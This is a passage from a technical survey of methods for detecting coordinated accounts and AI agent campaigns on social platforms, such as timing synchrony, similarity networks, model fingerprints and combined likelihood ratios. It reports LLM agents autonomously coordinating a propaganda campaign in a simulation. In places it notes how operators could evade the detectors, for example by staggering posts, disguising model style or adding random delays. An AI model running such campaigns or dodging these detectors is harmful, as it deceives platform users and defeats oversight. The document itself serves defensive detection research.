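A synchrony detector needs a rule for what counts as acting together. The simplest rule divides time into bins of, say, two minutes and counts the bins in which both accounts acted. This misses two actions a second apart if they fall on either side of a bin boundary, so many detectors use a sliding window, which counts any two actions within a fixed time of each other. Most detectors also require both actions to have the same target, such as the same page or post.

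The detector then compares the count with a null model, which predicts how many matches independent accounts would produce. Suppose two accounts each post 20 times a day at random times. A day has 720 two-minute bins, so they would share an average of 20 × 20 / 720 = 0.56 bins a day by chance, or about 7.8 in 14 days. If the number of shared bins follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the probability of seeing 25 or more in 14 days is about 7 in 10 million.

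10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, and about 36 of those would reach 25 shared bins by chance, so a count that seems conclusive for a single pair is not conclusive when every pair is tested. Raising the threshold to 28 solves this problem, but a wrong null model is harder to fix. If all the accounts post only during the same eight hours, each day has 240 usable bins, and a pair would share about 23 bins by chance.

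| | Posts spread over 24 hours | Posts in the same 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bins expected in 14 days | 7.8 | 23.3 |
| Probability of 25 or more | 7 in 10 million | 39% |
| Chance pairs with 25 or more, out of 50 million | 36 | 19.6 million |
| Chance pairs with 28 or more, out of 50 million | 0.8 | 9.6 million |

Requiring the same target helps a lot. If each account chose evenly among 100 targets, the expected number of matches would fall from 7.8 to 0.08, or from 23 to 0.23 with the shared eight hours. People do not choose evenly, so the real gain is smaller.

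Finally, the detector links the pairs that match too often and looks for clusters. Most likely, no two of the 36 chance pairs would share an account, while a coordinated group of ten can produce 45 linked pairs. But clustering also depends on the null model, because with more than about 5,000 random pairs among 10,000 accounts, unrelated accounts start to join into one giant cluster.

### Detectors at Facebook and on Twitter

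Facebook used a detector called CopyCatch to find groups of users who Liked the same Pages at around the same times. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines lockstep behavior as at least *n* users all Liking the same *m* or more Pages, with their Likes on each Page falling within a set time of one another. A looser version lets each user miss a few Pages. Checking every combination would take far too long, so CopyCatch starts from a sample of Likes and alternately adjusts the time windows and the set of Pages to include more users.

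Each Page has its own window, so an operator gains nothing by waiting a month between Pages. This limits the rate at which the whole group can act. Suppose *n* is 20, *m* is 5 and the window is a week. An operator with 1,000 accounts can have all of them Like four Pages at once without being detected. After that, no more than 19 of them can Like any further Page within the same week, which is fewer than three Likes a day for that Page. This limit applies to an operator who uses up those four Pages immediately. Finding the best possible attack is an open problem in graph theory.

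Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and found deceptive Likes in all of them. Five came from fake accounts. The other 17 came from malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen credentials or social engineering, which can make real people's accounts act together. SybilRank could easily miss such accounts, since their owners have genuine friends. Beutel and colleagues also planted 20 attacks in an artificial network. One run caught nearly all the members of the large groups and flagged nobody wrongly, but did poorly on groups barely big enough to meet the definition.

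CopyCatch assumes that a user can Like a Page only once. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which also handles actions that people repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Two actions match if they involve the same object (such as a page, an app or an internet address) and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions, counting each matched pair once. If each account acts 50 times in a week and 40 of its actions match the other's, the similarity is 40 / (50 + 50 − 40), or 0.67. SynchroTrap links all pairs of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a cluster.

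In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's other defenses had missed about 1.9 million of those accounts. Security staff checked random samples and estimated precision at 99.0% for Page Likes, 99.7% for Instagram follows and 100% for the other three uses. Those rates still imply about 9,000 wrongly flagged accounts in a month.

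This precision is remarkable given how rare coordinated accounts are, but it depends partly on a minimum cluster size. The Facebook team discarded clusters below about 200 accounts because almost every account in larger clusters turned out to be malicious. The result is therefore not evidence of similar precision for a group of ten agents. Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target without matching too often, however many an operator owns. With one-hour windows over a week, that limit is a 50-digit number, so it would not stop a staggered campaign.

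On Twitter, DeBot collected tweets on trending topics, used a fast filter to pick out accounts that seemed synchronized, watched those for a few hours, and reported the ones whose activity was highly correlated. It found about 1,500 new accounts a day and had archived more than 710,000 by February 2017. Chavoshi and colleagues say its false-positive rate is almost zero, arguing that people's activity does not stay highly correlated. The outside evidence is less clear. Twitter suspended about 45% of a test set within 12 weeks, and an early version of Botometer flagged 59%. Neither Twitter nor Botometer identifies bots reliably, so these figures could reflect their mistakes or DeBot's. A more direct check found that 78% of the synchronized tweets also had the same text or original author.

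RTbust groups accounts by the pattern of their retweet times. A neural network compresses each account's history into a few numbers, and a clustering algorithm finds dense groups, on the theory that people's timing varies more than bots' does. RTbust reached an F1 score of 0.87, while the best competing method reached 0.76. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. RTbust also uncovered two previously unknown botnets with hundreds of accounts. But 51% of the roughly 1,000 labeled accounts were bots, so precision would be lower on a platform where bots are rarer. The method also relies on unrelated accounts having different rhythms, which is doubtful for AI agents that use the same software.

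### How schedules put unrelated agents in step

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour in some setups. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook's installation file also included an instruction for agents to check the platform every 30 minutes. Li gives the interval as four hours or more. Moltbook changed its instructions six times during the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, which may explain the difference.

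A shared interval is enough to make the null model in the example above wrong. Suppose unrelated agents wake exactly every 30 minutes, and each posts at 20 of its 48 daily heartbeats, chosen at random. Half an hour contains 15 two-minute bins, so one pair in 15 will wake in the same bin by chance. Those pairs will share about 117 bins in two weeks, and all other pairs will share none. The average across pairs is still 7.8, but the probability of reaching 25 rises from 7 in 10 million to about one in 15.

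Real schedules drift, which weakens this effect, but other settings strengthen it. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a scheduler that can run a task either after a set interval or at a set time of day, with a tolerance of five minutes. If different owners all choose 9:00, their agents will act within minutes of one another every morning. Agents that have reached a rate limit may also all resume when it resets, and many interval timers may restart together after an outage.

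Changes to a platform's rules can affect everyone's behavior at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that new rate limits and content filters on Moltbook changed agents' behavior immediately, and that a redesign of the heartbeat instructions after March 1 halved the number of daily posts.

Time zones matter even for agents that can run at any hour, because their owners sleep. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (2026) reviews evidence that posting times depend strongly enough on where people live to reveal a community's time zone. Both OpenClaw and the scheduler in *Good to Go* let owners restrict an agent to active hours. Agents whose owners live in the same region may therefore resemble the accounts in the eight-hour column of the table.

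One way to account for schedules is to shift one agent's record by a whole day and recount the shared bins. The two agents with matching heartbeats would still share about eight bins a day, so their schedules explain the overlap. Agents that responded to the same posts within minutes would lose most of their matches. Matches caused by a shared news event would also disappear, so the shift can't rule out that explanation. It would also miss a coordinated group that acts at the same times every day.

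### Synchrony on Moltbook

Li found four accounts on Moltbook that wrote 131,399 comments between them, almost a third of those in Li's initial sample. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 76% of the gaps were under a minute. Li calls this direct evidence of coordinated manipulation.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of the comments date from February 5, when the busiest account averaged one every two seconds. Accounts that active will often comment close together by chance, and Li does not estimate how often. Commenting also surged across the platform between February 4 and 6, which Zerhoudi and colleagues trace to a change in Moltbook's instructions. The four accounts' comments were more varied than other agents' comments, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator. Common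 control is still the most likely explanation, because all four accounts had been nearly inactive before February 5, favored new posts with few upvotes, and almost stopped commenting afterwards.

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for coordination across the platform, using 30 days of data starting January 28 that include 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It defines a coordination episode as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same target within ten minutes, and merges overlapping windows. This definition yields 5,479 episodes on posts, which involved nearly nine agents on average and lasted about four minutes.

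They then compared each coordinated post with others from the same community and about the same time. Coordinated posts received about six times as many comments and upvotes in their first five days (506% more). They also appeared 243% more often in periodic snapshots of Moltbook's feeds. Mukherjee and colleagues present these figures as associations, because an interesting post will attract both a quick burst of comments and more attention later, even without coordination. The comments in the burst also count toward the engagement total. The 243% figure is especially uncertain because the 31 snapshots contain only 3,100 post appearances, fewer than the number of coordinated posts.

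The results vary with the definition of an episode:

| Minimum agents | Window (minutes) | Episodes on posts | Extra engagement | Extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7,485 | 487% | 185% |
| 3 | 10 | 5,010 | 436% | 166% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,040 | 413% | 126% |
| 5 | 10 (main setting) | 5,479 | 506% | 243% |
| 7 | 5 | 3,211 | 402% | 112% |
| 7 | 10 | 2,058 | 352% | 102% |

Coordinated posts did better under all six definitions, but the effects were largest in the main setting. The episode counts are also puzzling. Requiring more agents should leave fewer qualifying posts, yet going from three agents to five within ten minutes raises the count from 5,010 to 5,479. Merging could explain this if a long episode under the looser rule splits into several under the stricter one. However, the study also reports 5,479 matched coordinated posts, which suggests one episode per post.

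The labels are also proxies. They combine bursts of activity with Moltbook's spam flags, which can be late or wrong, and nobody independently checked which agents were working together. There is also no null model for schedules. If 15 unrelated agents check a feed every 30 minutes at random offsets, an average of five will check it in any ten-minute window, so a prominent post could produce an episode without any coordination. Quick responses are normal on Moltbook, where Zerhoudi and colleagues report a median time to first comment of 55 seconds.

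Some of the effect comes from accounts linked to the platform. The X handle of Moltbook's creator was linked to 2,328 agents, while no other handle was linked to more than four. Without these agents' activity, the number of matched posts falls from 5,479 to 2,375, the extra engagement from 506% to 365%, and the extra exposure from 243% to 105%. Excluding all of them may be too broad, because they include the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion. One of those ten is eudaemon_0, which *Autoreflection* describes as building a security tool for its user.

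Repeated overlap between the same agents would be better evidence than a single burst, provided the null model accounts for how active they are. Subtext and cybercentry shared 211 posts, the most of any pair, but they were also the two most active agents. They would have shared about 64 posts by chance if they had spread their comments evenly over all posts. Attention on Moltbook is far from even, so the number expected by chance is probably higher. Another pair, ahmiao and moltalphahk, shared 131 posts although neither was among the ten most active agents. The same calculation gives them no more than about 13. They also replied directly to each other 260 times, so their actions clearly depended on one another. However, two agents that answer every reply could produce the same record without a common goal.

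## Behavior and content signals: doing and saying the same things

An operator can avoid timing detectors by spacing its agents' posts hours apart, but the agents still have to promote something. If they keep sharing the same links, hashtags or posts, the overlap builds up over weeks, no matter when each agent acted. Researchers measure this overlap with a similarity network, a graph that connects accounts whose behavior is unusually alike.

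### How to build a similarity network

The standard procedure comes from *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, in which Diogo Pacheco and colleagues showed that many earlier detectors, including SynchroTrap and DeBot, were special cases of a single method:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behavior that independent accounts would rarely have in common, such as retweeting the same posts. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
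2. List which accounts used which items, and how often.
3. Give rare items more weight. The usual weight, called TF-IDF, is *f* × ln(*N*/*n*), where *f* is how often the account used the item, *N* is the number of accounts, and *n* is how many of them used the item at all.
4. Compare each pair of accounts by cosine similarity. Multiply the two accounts' weights for each item, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists of weights (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The result is 0 if the accounts have nothing in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.
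5. Keep only the unusually strong ties and look for clusters among them.

For example, suppose 5,000 of 10,000 accounts shared each popular link, but only two shared each rare link. A popular link then has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, and a rare one has a weight of ln 5,000, or 8.52. Ana, Ben and Cara each shared ten popular links and one rare link. Ana has only the rare link in common with Ben, but all ten popular links in common with Cara.

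| Pair | Links in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 rare | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Ana and Cara | 10 popular | 0.91 | 0.06 |

Sharing the rare link adds 8.52² = 72.5 to a pair's total, and sharing the ten popular links adds 10 × 0.69² = 4.8. The gap would be smaller if the ten links were less popular, and the two pairs would tie if each had reached only about 7% of accounts.

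We should also be cautious about a score of 0.94 based on one shared link, since Ana and Ben may be cousins who both posted a page about a family wedding. More data helps. If each had also shared nine equally rare links that the other did not, their similarity would be only 0.10.

### What similarity networks have found

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five traces from Twitter:

| Trace | Ties kept | Result |
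|---|---|---|
| Account names that moved between accounts | Any shared name | 7,879 accounts, including six that posed as both pro-Trump and anti-Trump groups |
| Images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests | Strongest 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them |
| Order of hashtags during a day, around the 2018 US midterms | Identical sequences | 617 daily instances involving 1,809 accounts |
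| Retweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organization | Strongest 0.5% | Separate clusters for and against the organization |
| Posting times of accounts discussing cryptocurrencies | Strongest 0.5% | Schemes to inflate coin prices, along with other spam and advertising |

Keeping the strongest 0.5% of ties always leaves some ties, even if nobody is coordinating. The study had no null model, so people had to inspect the clusters by hand. Pacheco and colleagues suggested randomly shuffling the record of who shared what and checking how often equally strong ties appear. They also warned about share buttons on news sites, because unrelated readers who use them post identical text.

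Researchers still use the method. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applies it to retweets, hashtags, links, words and images. Its 11 main clusters contain 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the 49,333 that had any similarity to another account.

How well a trace works depends heavily on the campaign. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on accounts with known labels. One test used 1,140 genuine accounts and 1,140 accounts from a botnet that wrote its posts with ChatGPT. Comparing retweets gave an F1 score of 0.99, while comparing hashtags gave 0.34. Generating fresh text did not hide the botnet, because its accounts kept amplifying one another's posts.

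The same retweet detector averaged only 0.53 on 32 real influence campaigns. It scored at least 0.95 on four of them and zero on nine. Half of the accounts in each test were coordinated, so a detector that flagged every account would have scored 0.67. The retweet detector scored close to that on another 16 campaigns, between 0.61 and 0.73, so those results are hardly informative.

### Sequences of actions

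Accounts can also follow the same routine without sharing the same links or posts. In *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016) encode each account's history as a string of letters, which they call digital DNA. They write A for an original tweet, T for a reply and C for a retweet, so two tweets followed by a retweet and a reply become AACT. The detector then looks for the longest unbroken string shared by a given number of accounts.

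The researchers tested digital DNA on 991 automated accounts that had promoted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. The accounts had detailed profiles and thousands of followers, and they mostly posted quotes from famous people, but they all retweeted the candidate within minutes. About 400 of them shared the same sequence of 774 actions. When the researchers mixed the 991 with a similar number of genuine accounts, digital DNA found 97% of the bots with a precision of 98%. An earlier classifier that judged accounts one at a time found 17%. Digital DNA also found 86% of 464 accounts that advertised Amazon products, and it flagged no genuine accounts in that test.

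When the letters stood for what each tweet contained (such as a link, hashtag or picture) instead of the tweet's type, the Amazon accounts no longer looked clearly different from genuine ones.

In a follow-up, *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) found that the method did worse when bots were 1% of accounts than when they were 10%. They also shuffled the order of each bot's actions 1,000 times. The strings the bots shared became shorter, but the bots still stood out because most of their actions were of one kind, while genuine accounts had a more even mix. So the method partly detects monotony, which unrelated accounts can share. For example, two independent accounts with 3,200 actions each, 99% of them retweets, would typically share a run of about 320 retweets.

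Exact matching is also fragile, because a single extra reply in the middle of a 774-action run cuts the match in half. An AI agent that chooses each action as it goes will rarely repeat another agent's history exactly. Cresci and colleagues suggest looking for common sequences that allow gaps, which would catch looser routines but probably also match more unrelated accounts.

Ariyarathne and colleagues add symbols for pauses and content, then measure how much an account's behavior changes from one session to the next. Members of the same campaign tend to change by similar amounts. This method averaged an F1 of 0.88 on the 32 campaigns, compared with 0.53 for the retweet detector. The comparison is not entirely fair because the new method learned from labeled accounts, including other members of the same campaign, while the retweet detector needs no labels. The result is good evidence that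 investigators who know part of a campaign can find the rest, but much weaker evidence that they could find a new campaign.

### The meaning of posts

Agents that write their own posts may not repeat any wording, so their posts have to be compared by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity can then compare two posts as it compares two accounts.

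*TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram for testing detectors, counts two posts as a match if they appear within six hours of each other and their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.85. The embedding model handles both English and Russian, so a post can match its translation. *TeleTwin* divides the number of matches by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts, so that busy channels don't score high just because they post a lot. Twenty matches between channels with 100 and 400 posts would give a score of 20/200, or 0.10. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) uses the same embedding model with a threshold of 0.82 to allow for paraphrasing.

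The main weakness of embeddings is that people who discuss the same subject also write posts with similar meanings. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) found high similarity in r/CredibleDefense, a Reddit forum about military affairs, and attributed it to specialist vocabulary. The Telegram channel rybar had the most uniform posts of any source during most of the events studied, but it ranked lowest among the Telegram channels when the study combined uniformity with other measures, such as timing.

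Embeddings also miss groups that divide the work. If one agent praises a candidate, another jokes about the opponent, and a third complains about traffic to seem ordinary, their posts may have little meaning in common even though they follow one plan.

### The University of Southern California simulation

Orlando and colleagues at the University of Southern California and elsewhere measured several of these traces in their simulation of ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. The table below compares the simulation's three levels of awareness. In each planning discussion, every campaign agent proposed three tactics, and a separate agent merged the proposals into a list of five for everyone to follow. The researchers ran the simulation three times at each level, for 50 rounds each time.

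| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (share of possible ties within the group that exist) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Reciprocity (share of ties that go both ways) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | Not reported |
| Text similarity | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Shared reposts (cosine similarity with TF-IDF) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

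The ties in the first two rows are comments and re-shares. By these measures, agents that knew their teammates coordinated as closely as agents that planned together. But knowing teammates raised the shared-repost measure by only 0.03, compared with 0.07 for group planning.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from awareness alone. According to the main text, no agents received explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to the appendix, the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". Agents given that prompt may have coordinated because of the instructions.

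A detector could use text similarity and shared reposts directly, because it can calculate both for any pair of accounts. I think shared reposts are more useful, since sincere supporters of a candidate will also write similar things. But the study did not run a detector, and the table gives only averages. We can't calculate a false-positive rate without knowing how much individual pairs varied.

Density and reciprocity are harder to use because the researchers calculated them for a group whose members they already knew. An investigator would first have to find a candidate group and then compare it with other groups of the same size, such as circles of friends. The densities are also high partly because the group is small. Ten agents have only 90 possible directed ties, so a density of 0.89 means about 80 existed after 50 rounds. A campaign of 1,000 agents would have almost a million possible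 ties and could not form most of them so quickly.

The campaign's hashtag would have been an excellent signal at the start, when only the ten agents used it. But the campaign's goal was to spread the hashtag, which eventually appeared in 42% to 54% of original posts, depending on the version. The more widely a hashtag is used, the lower its TF-IDF weight, so an investigator should look at who used it first.

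All 50 agents ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the experiment can't show how a campaign would look among people or among agents built on different models. It also covered only one campaign, whose agents were not told to avoid detection. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on the small population, but the other limitations remain.

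### Fingerprints of AI agents

AI agents also leave traces that people do not, including the style of the underlying model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each model, and they identified which model had written a new text with up to 99% accuracy. They distinguished two versions of the same small model, only one of which had been trained to follow instructions, 96.8% of the time.

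However, style is easy to disguise. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told agents running on five different models to claim to be GPT-4o. Across these five models and the real GPT-4o, a style classifier identified the true model only 29.6% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

The way agents used tools identified them much more reliably. The researchers asked each agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool's input field. Models split text into pieces differently, so some made mistakes, and the tool returned an error that the agent then tried to fix. The classifier was right 66.8% of the time using only the first error, 77.0% using counts of the kinds of fixes each agent tried, and 96.0% when it also used the order of those fixes. As in digital DNA, much of the information is in the sequence. The method needed 50 test strings to reach 96.0%, but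 ten were enough for 92.8%. The models were all from 2024, so these numbers may not hold for current ones.

Coding agents also have recognizable habits. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave agents tasks that tested whether they checked their edits, how they recovered from failures, and what they did when a specification contradicted a test. The method used these choices to identify an agent's underlying model from among 24 candidates, and was right 91% to 99% of the time. It needed separate reference data for each harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the researchers added models the method had not seen before, it separated known models from unknown ones with about 80% accuracy.

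Both methods require giving the agent a test. A website can instead watch agents passively. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models that browsed Wikipedia and Amazon while a script recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the pauses between them. A classifier trained on these records had an average F1 of 0.27 after ten events, 0.72 after 100 and 0.75 for complete visits. Pauses were the most informative feature. Adding random delays greatly reduced the classifier's performance, but retraining it on delayed visits restored most of the loss.

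A classifier trained on one harness performed close to chance on another, so the fingerprint is specific to a combination of model and harness. This could help in finding agents with a common operator, because fewer unrelated agents will share both a model and a harness than share a model alone.

Reused instructions could narrow the match further. When Lugoloobi and colleagues told all the agents to follow the same fixed procedure on a shopping task, the original classifier's F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.443. Instructions therefore change behavior in ways that a website can observe. After retraining, the classifier's F1 reached 0.955, so agents on different models still behaved differently under the same procedure. But the study did not test whether a website could recognize that two agents had the same instructions, which an investigator would need to do.

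A matching fingerprint is stronger evidence when it is rare, just as a rare link counts for more in a similarity network. Suppose an operator runs all its agents on one model, and a share *s* of all agents use that model. The likelihood ratio for a match is 1/*s*, which is 2.5 if 40% of agents use the model and 100 if 1% do. Identification errors reduce the ratio quickly. If a classifier recognizes the rare model 96% of the time but also mistakes 0.4% of other agents for it, the ratio falls from 100 to about 50. An operator can weaken the signal much more by using the most popular model or by spreading its agents across several models.

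## Combining weak signals into one judgment

A matching model fingerprint, a shared rare link or a habit of posting in the same minute might each make coordination a few times more likely. If only one account in 1,000 is coordinated, none of these is enough to accuse anyone. The case for combining them has three premises:

1. Each signal is more common among coordinated accounts than among others.
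2. The signals are not copies of one another, so each adds evidence that the others did not.
3. Investigators know roughly how common coordination is before they look at any signal.

If all three hold, enough weak signals can be decisive together. The rule for combining them multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each signal, as SybilEdge does with friend requests:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₖ

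Suppose there are five independent signals, and each appears in 80% of coordinated accounts and 20% of others. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 4, so all five together have a ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024. If 1 in 1,000 accounts is coordinated, seeing all five signals raises the odds that an account is coordinated from 1:999 to 1,024:999, which is a probability of about 51%. In a population of a million, 328 of the 1,000 coordinated accounts would show all five signals, and so would 320 of the 999,000 others.

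If the five signals amount to only three independent ones, the combined ratio is 64 and the probability is about 6%.

Missing signals also count. An account without one of these signals is four times as likely to be uncoordinated, so four matches and one miss give a ratio of 4⁴ / 4, which is 64 again. An investigator who counts only the matches will overstate the evidence for coordination.

Small errors in the ratios compound too. If each true ratio is 3 instead of 4, the probability falls from 51% to 20%. If the ratios are correct but the true prevalence is one in 10,000, it falls from 51% to 9%. Investigators can estimate how often ordinary accounts show a signal by sampling many of them, but for coordinated accounts they have only the groups that somebody has already caught.

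### When signals repeat one another

Correlated signals are the main danger in multiplying likelihood ratios, because the method treats each signal as independent evidence and the result doesn't show the error. Suppose two agents write in the same style, make the same tool errors and pause for similar times between clicks. All three matches could occur because their owners chose the same model and harness, in which case multiplying the three ratios would count that shared choice three times.

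The rule for combining signals requires them to be independent among uncoordinated accounts and, separately, among coordinated ones. They can still be correlated across all accounts, because coordination itself makes them occur together. Analysts therefore have to measure dependence within each group, for example by checking whether uncoordinated accounts that share hashtags also tend to share links.

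There is a simple correction if the scores are roughly normally distributed and every pair of signals has the same correlation *ρ* within both groups. *M* equally strong signals are then worth

*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With five signals and a correlation of 1/6, this comes to exactly three, so a correlation of only 0.17 is enough to lower the probability from 51% to 6%. With a correlation of 0.5 it would be about 1%. Adding more signals of the same kind does not solve the problem, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Even a hundred signals with a correlation of 1/6 would be worth fewer than six independent ones.

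With enough labeled accounts, investigators can avoid the formula and count how often each combination of signals occurs in each group. Five yes-or-no signals have only 32 combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so most would never appear in the sample.

*Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between five kinds of shared behavior on Twitter: retweets, replies, links, mentions and hashtags. In 11 million tweets about the 2019 UK election, 71% of the ties in the retweet network also appeared in the mention network, and one clustering algorithm found the same large communities in both. A second algorithm found three communities in the mention network that the retweet network lacked. Retweets and replies had no large communities in common.

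An investigator with these data should count shared retweets and shared mentions as little more than one signal, but shared replies probably add new information. The election data had no labels, however, so the overlap reflects the behavior of both ordinary users and any coordinated groups among them.

### How much combining can gain

In theory, combining signals makes weaker coordination detectable. Iannucci and colleagues show that if *M* independent signals are equally strong, each needs to be only 1/√*M* as strong as a single signal would have to be. They measure strength using p-values. Each p-value is the probability that independent accounts would look at least as synchronized as the pair in question.

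To detect a group of ten among 10,000 accounts from one signal, a test that a computer can run in reasonable time would need the group's pairs to have a typical p-value of about 6 in a million, according to their formulas. With five signals, a typical p-value of about 1 in 400 on each would be enough. These figures are approximate because the formulas are most accurate for large populations.

The gain was much smaller on 26 campaigns that Twitter had identified. The test covered seven behaviors, but a typical pair of accounts had shared items to compare in only 1.34 of them. Different behaviors also involved different members of a campaign, so adding up the behaviors averaged strong evidence with weak. Pooling made a campaign easy to detect, by the theory's standard, only when at least one behavior had already done so alone.

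Combining behaviors also made it harder to identify the campaign's members. Depending on the null model, the median F1 was between 0.02 and 0.39 on the summed network, compared with 0.37 to 0.69 on the single behaviors that the theory classed as easy. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the summed network, where the task was to find nearly the whole campaign in a larger population.

### Rules for combining signals

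The simplest rules count signals. The table below applies four such rules to the earlier example of a million accounts, of which 1,000 are coordinated. Each of the five independent signals appears in 80% of coordinated accounts and 20% of others.

| Rule | Coordinated accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any signal | Almost 1,000 | 671,648 | 0.1% |
| At least three | 942 | 57,862 | 1.6% |
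| At least four | 737 | 6,713 | 10% |
| All five | 328 | 320 | 51% |

Flagging an account whenever any one test is positive is risky, even when each test is strict. Five independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of uncoordinated accounts. Requiring all five to be positive would wrongly flag only one in ten billion, but it would miss every group that avoids even one of the behaviors.

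In the UK election data from Mannocci and colleagues, 39,646 accounts had a strong tie to another account in at least one behavior, but only 257 had such ties in all five. In their data from a Russian campaign, the numbers were 6,921 and six, although Twitter had attributed 3,293 of the accounts in that dataset to the campaign.

Counting signals gives each one the same weight. If some signals are stronger than others, a better rule is to multiply their likelihood ratios, or equivalently to add the logarithms of those ratios. The ratios are often unknown, so researchers tend to combine similarity scores or p-values instead.

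Raw similarity between accounts is a poor signal of coordination because it depends on how active the accounts are. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Cuban campaign, in which two pairs of accounts had about the same hashtag similarity (0.74). Random sharing would produce this much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

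They converted similarities in retweets, hashtags and links into p-values and tested different ways of combining them on nine campaigns. For each pair of accounts, they either kept the smallest of the three p-values or multiplied them. They then scored each account using only its most suspicious partner or by multiplying across all of its partners. Averaging their results over the nine campaigns gives these AUCs:

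| | Most suspicious partner only | All partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Smallest p-value** | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| **Product of p-values** | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Combining behaviors helped a lot when the score used only one partner, but hardly at all when it used every partner. So resembling many accounts seems to matter more than resembling them in several ways. Results also varied widely between campaigns, which the averages don't show. The version that multiplied everything scored close to 1 on a Venezuelan campaign but 0.34, well below chance, on one of the Iranian ones.

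Multiplying p-values also differs from multiplying likelihood ratios. A p-value of 0.5 is unremarkable, yet ten of them multiply to 0.001, so an account can look suspicious just because it has many partners. Fisher's method corrects for this by comparing the product with what the same number of random p-values would give, and for ten p-values of 0.5 it gives an overall p-value of 0.84. But it still assumes independence, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that neither behaviors nor partners are independent.

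Another approach merges the similarity networks themselves. The usual version links two accounts if they have a tie in any of the networks. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) criticizes this version for treating every tie as equally meaningful. If one network links accounts that post from the same app, for example, everyone who uses a popular app will look alike. The paper therefore calculates a p-value for each tie before merging the networks.

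Adding up weighted ties instead still leaves noise. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) points out that random coordination with other users can obscure the true group in the merged network. An alternative is to keep the networks separate but link each account to itself across them, so a community can span several behaviors. In the Russian data, one algorithm of this kind found 40 communities of campaign accounts, substantially more than merging did, but a second found about the same number either way.

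A classifier trained on labeled accounts can learn both how much weight to give each signal and how the signals depend on one another. It is the most flexible option, but also the most likely to learn patterns that hold only in its training data.

### Higher criticism

Adding up evidence works best when most tests contain some of it, and keeping only the smallest p-value works best when a single test is strong. Neither method suits a company that compares one agent with 1,000 others and finds that a handful of the comparisons are slightly unusual. Higher criticism, which the statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's, is a test for this situation.

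The test asks whether there are too many small p-values, without deciding in advance what counts as small. For *N* p-values, it calculates this number at many thresholds *t* and keeps the largest result:

(number of p-values up to *t* − *Nt*) / √(*Nt*(1 − *t*))

Suppose that 25 of the 1,000 comparisons have p-values up to 0.01, where chance predicts 10, and 60 have p-values up to 0.05, where chance predicts 50. The formula gives 4.8 at the first threshold and 1.5 at the second. If no single p-value is below 0.00005, no comparison would be significant after the standard correction for 1,000 tests. Higher criticism would still point to a real excess, but a simulation is needed to determine how surprising 4.8 is, because the test uses the largest value over many thresholds.

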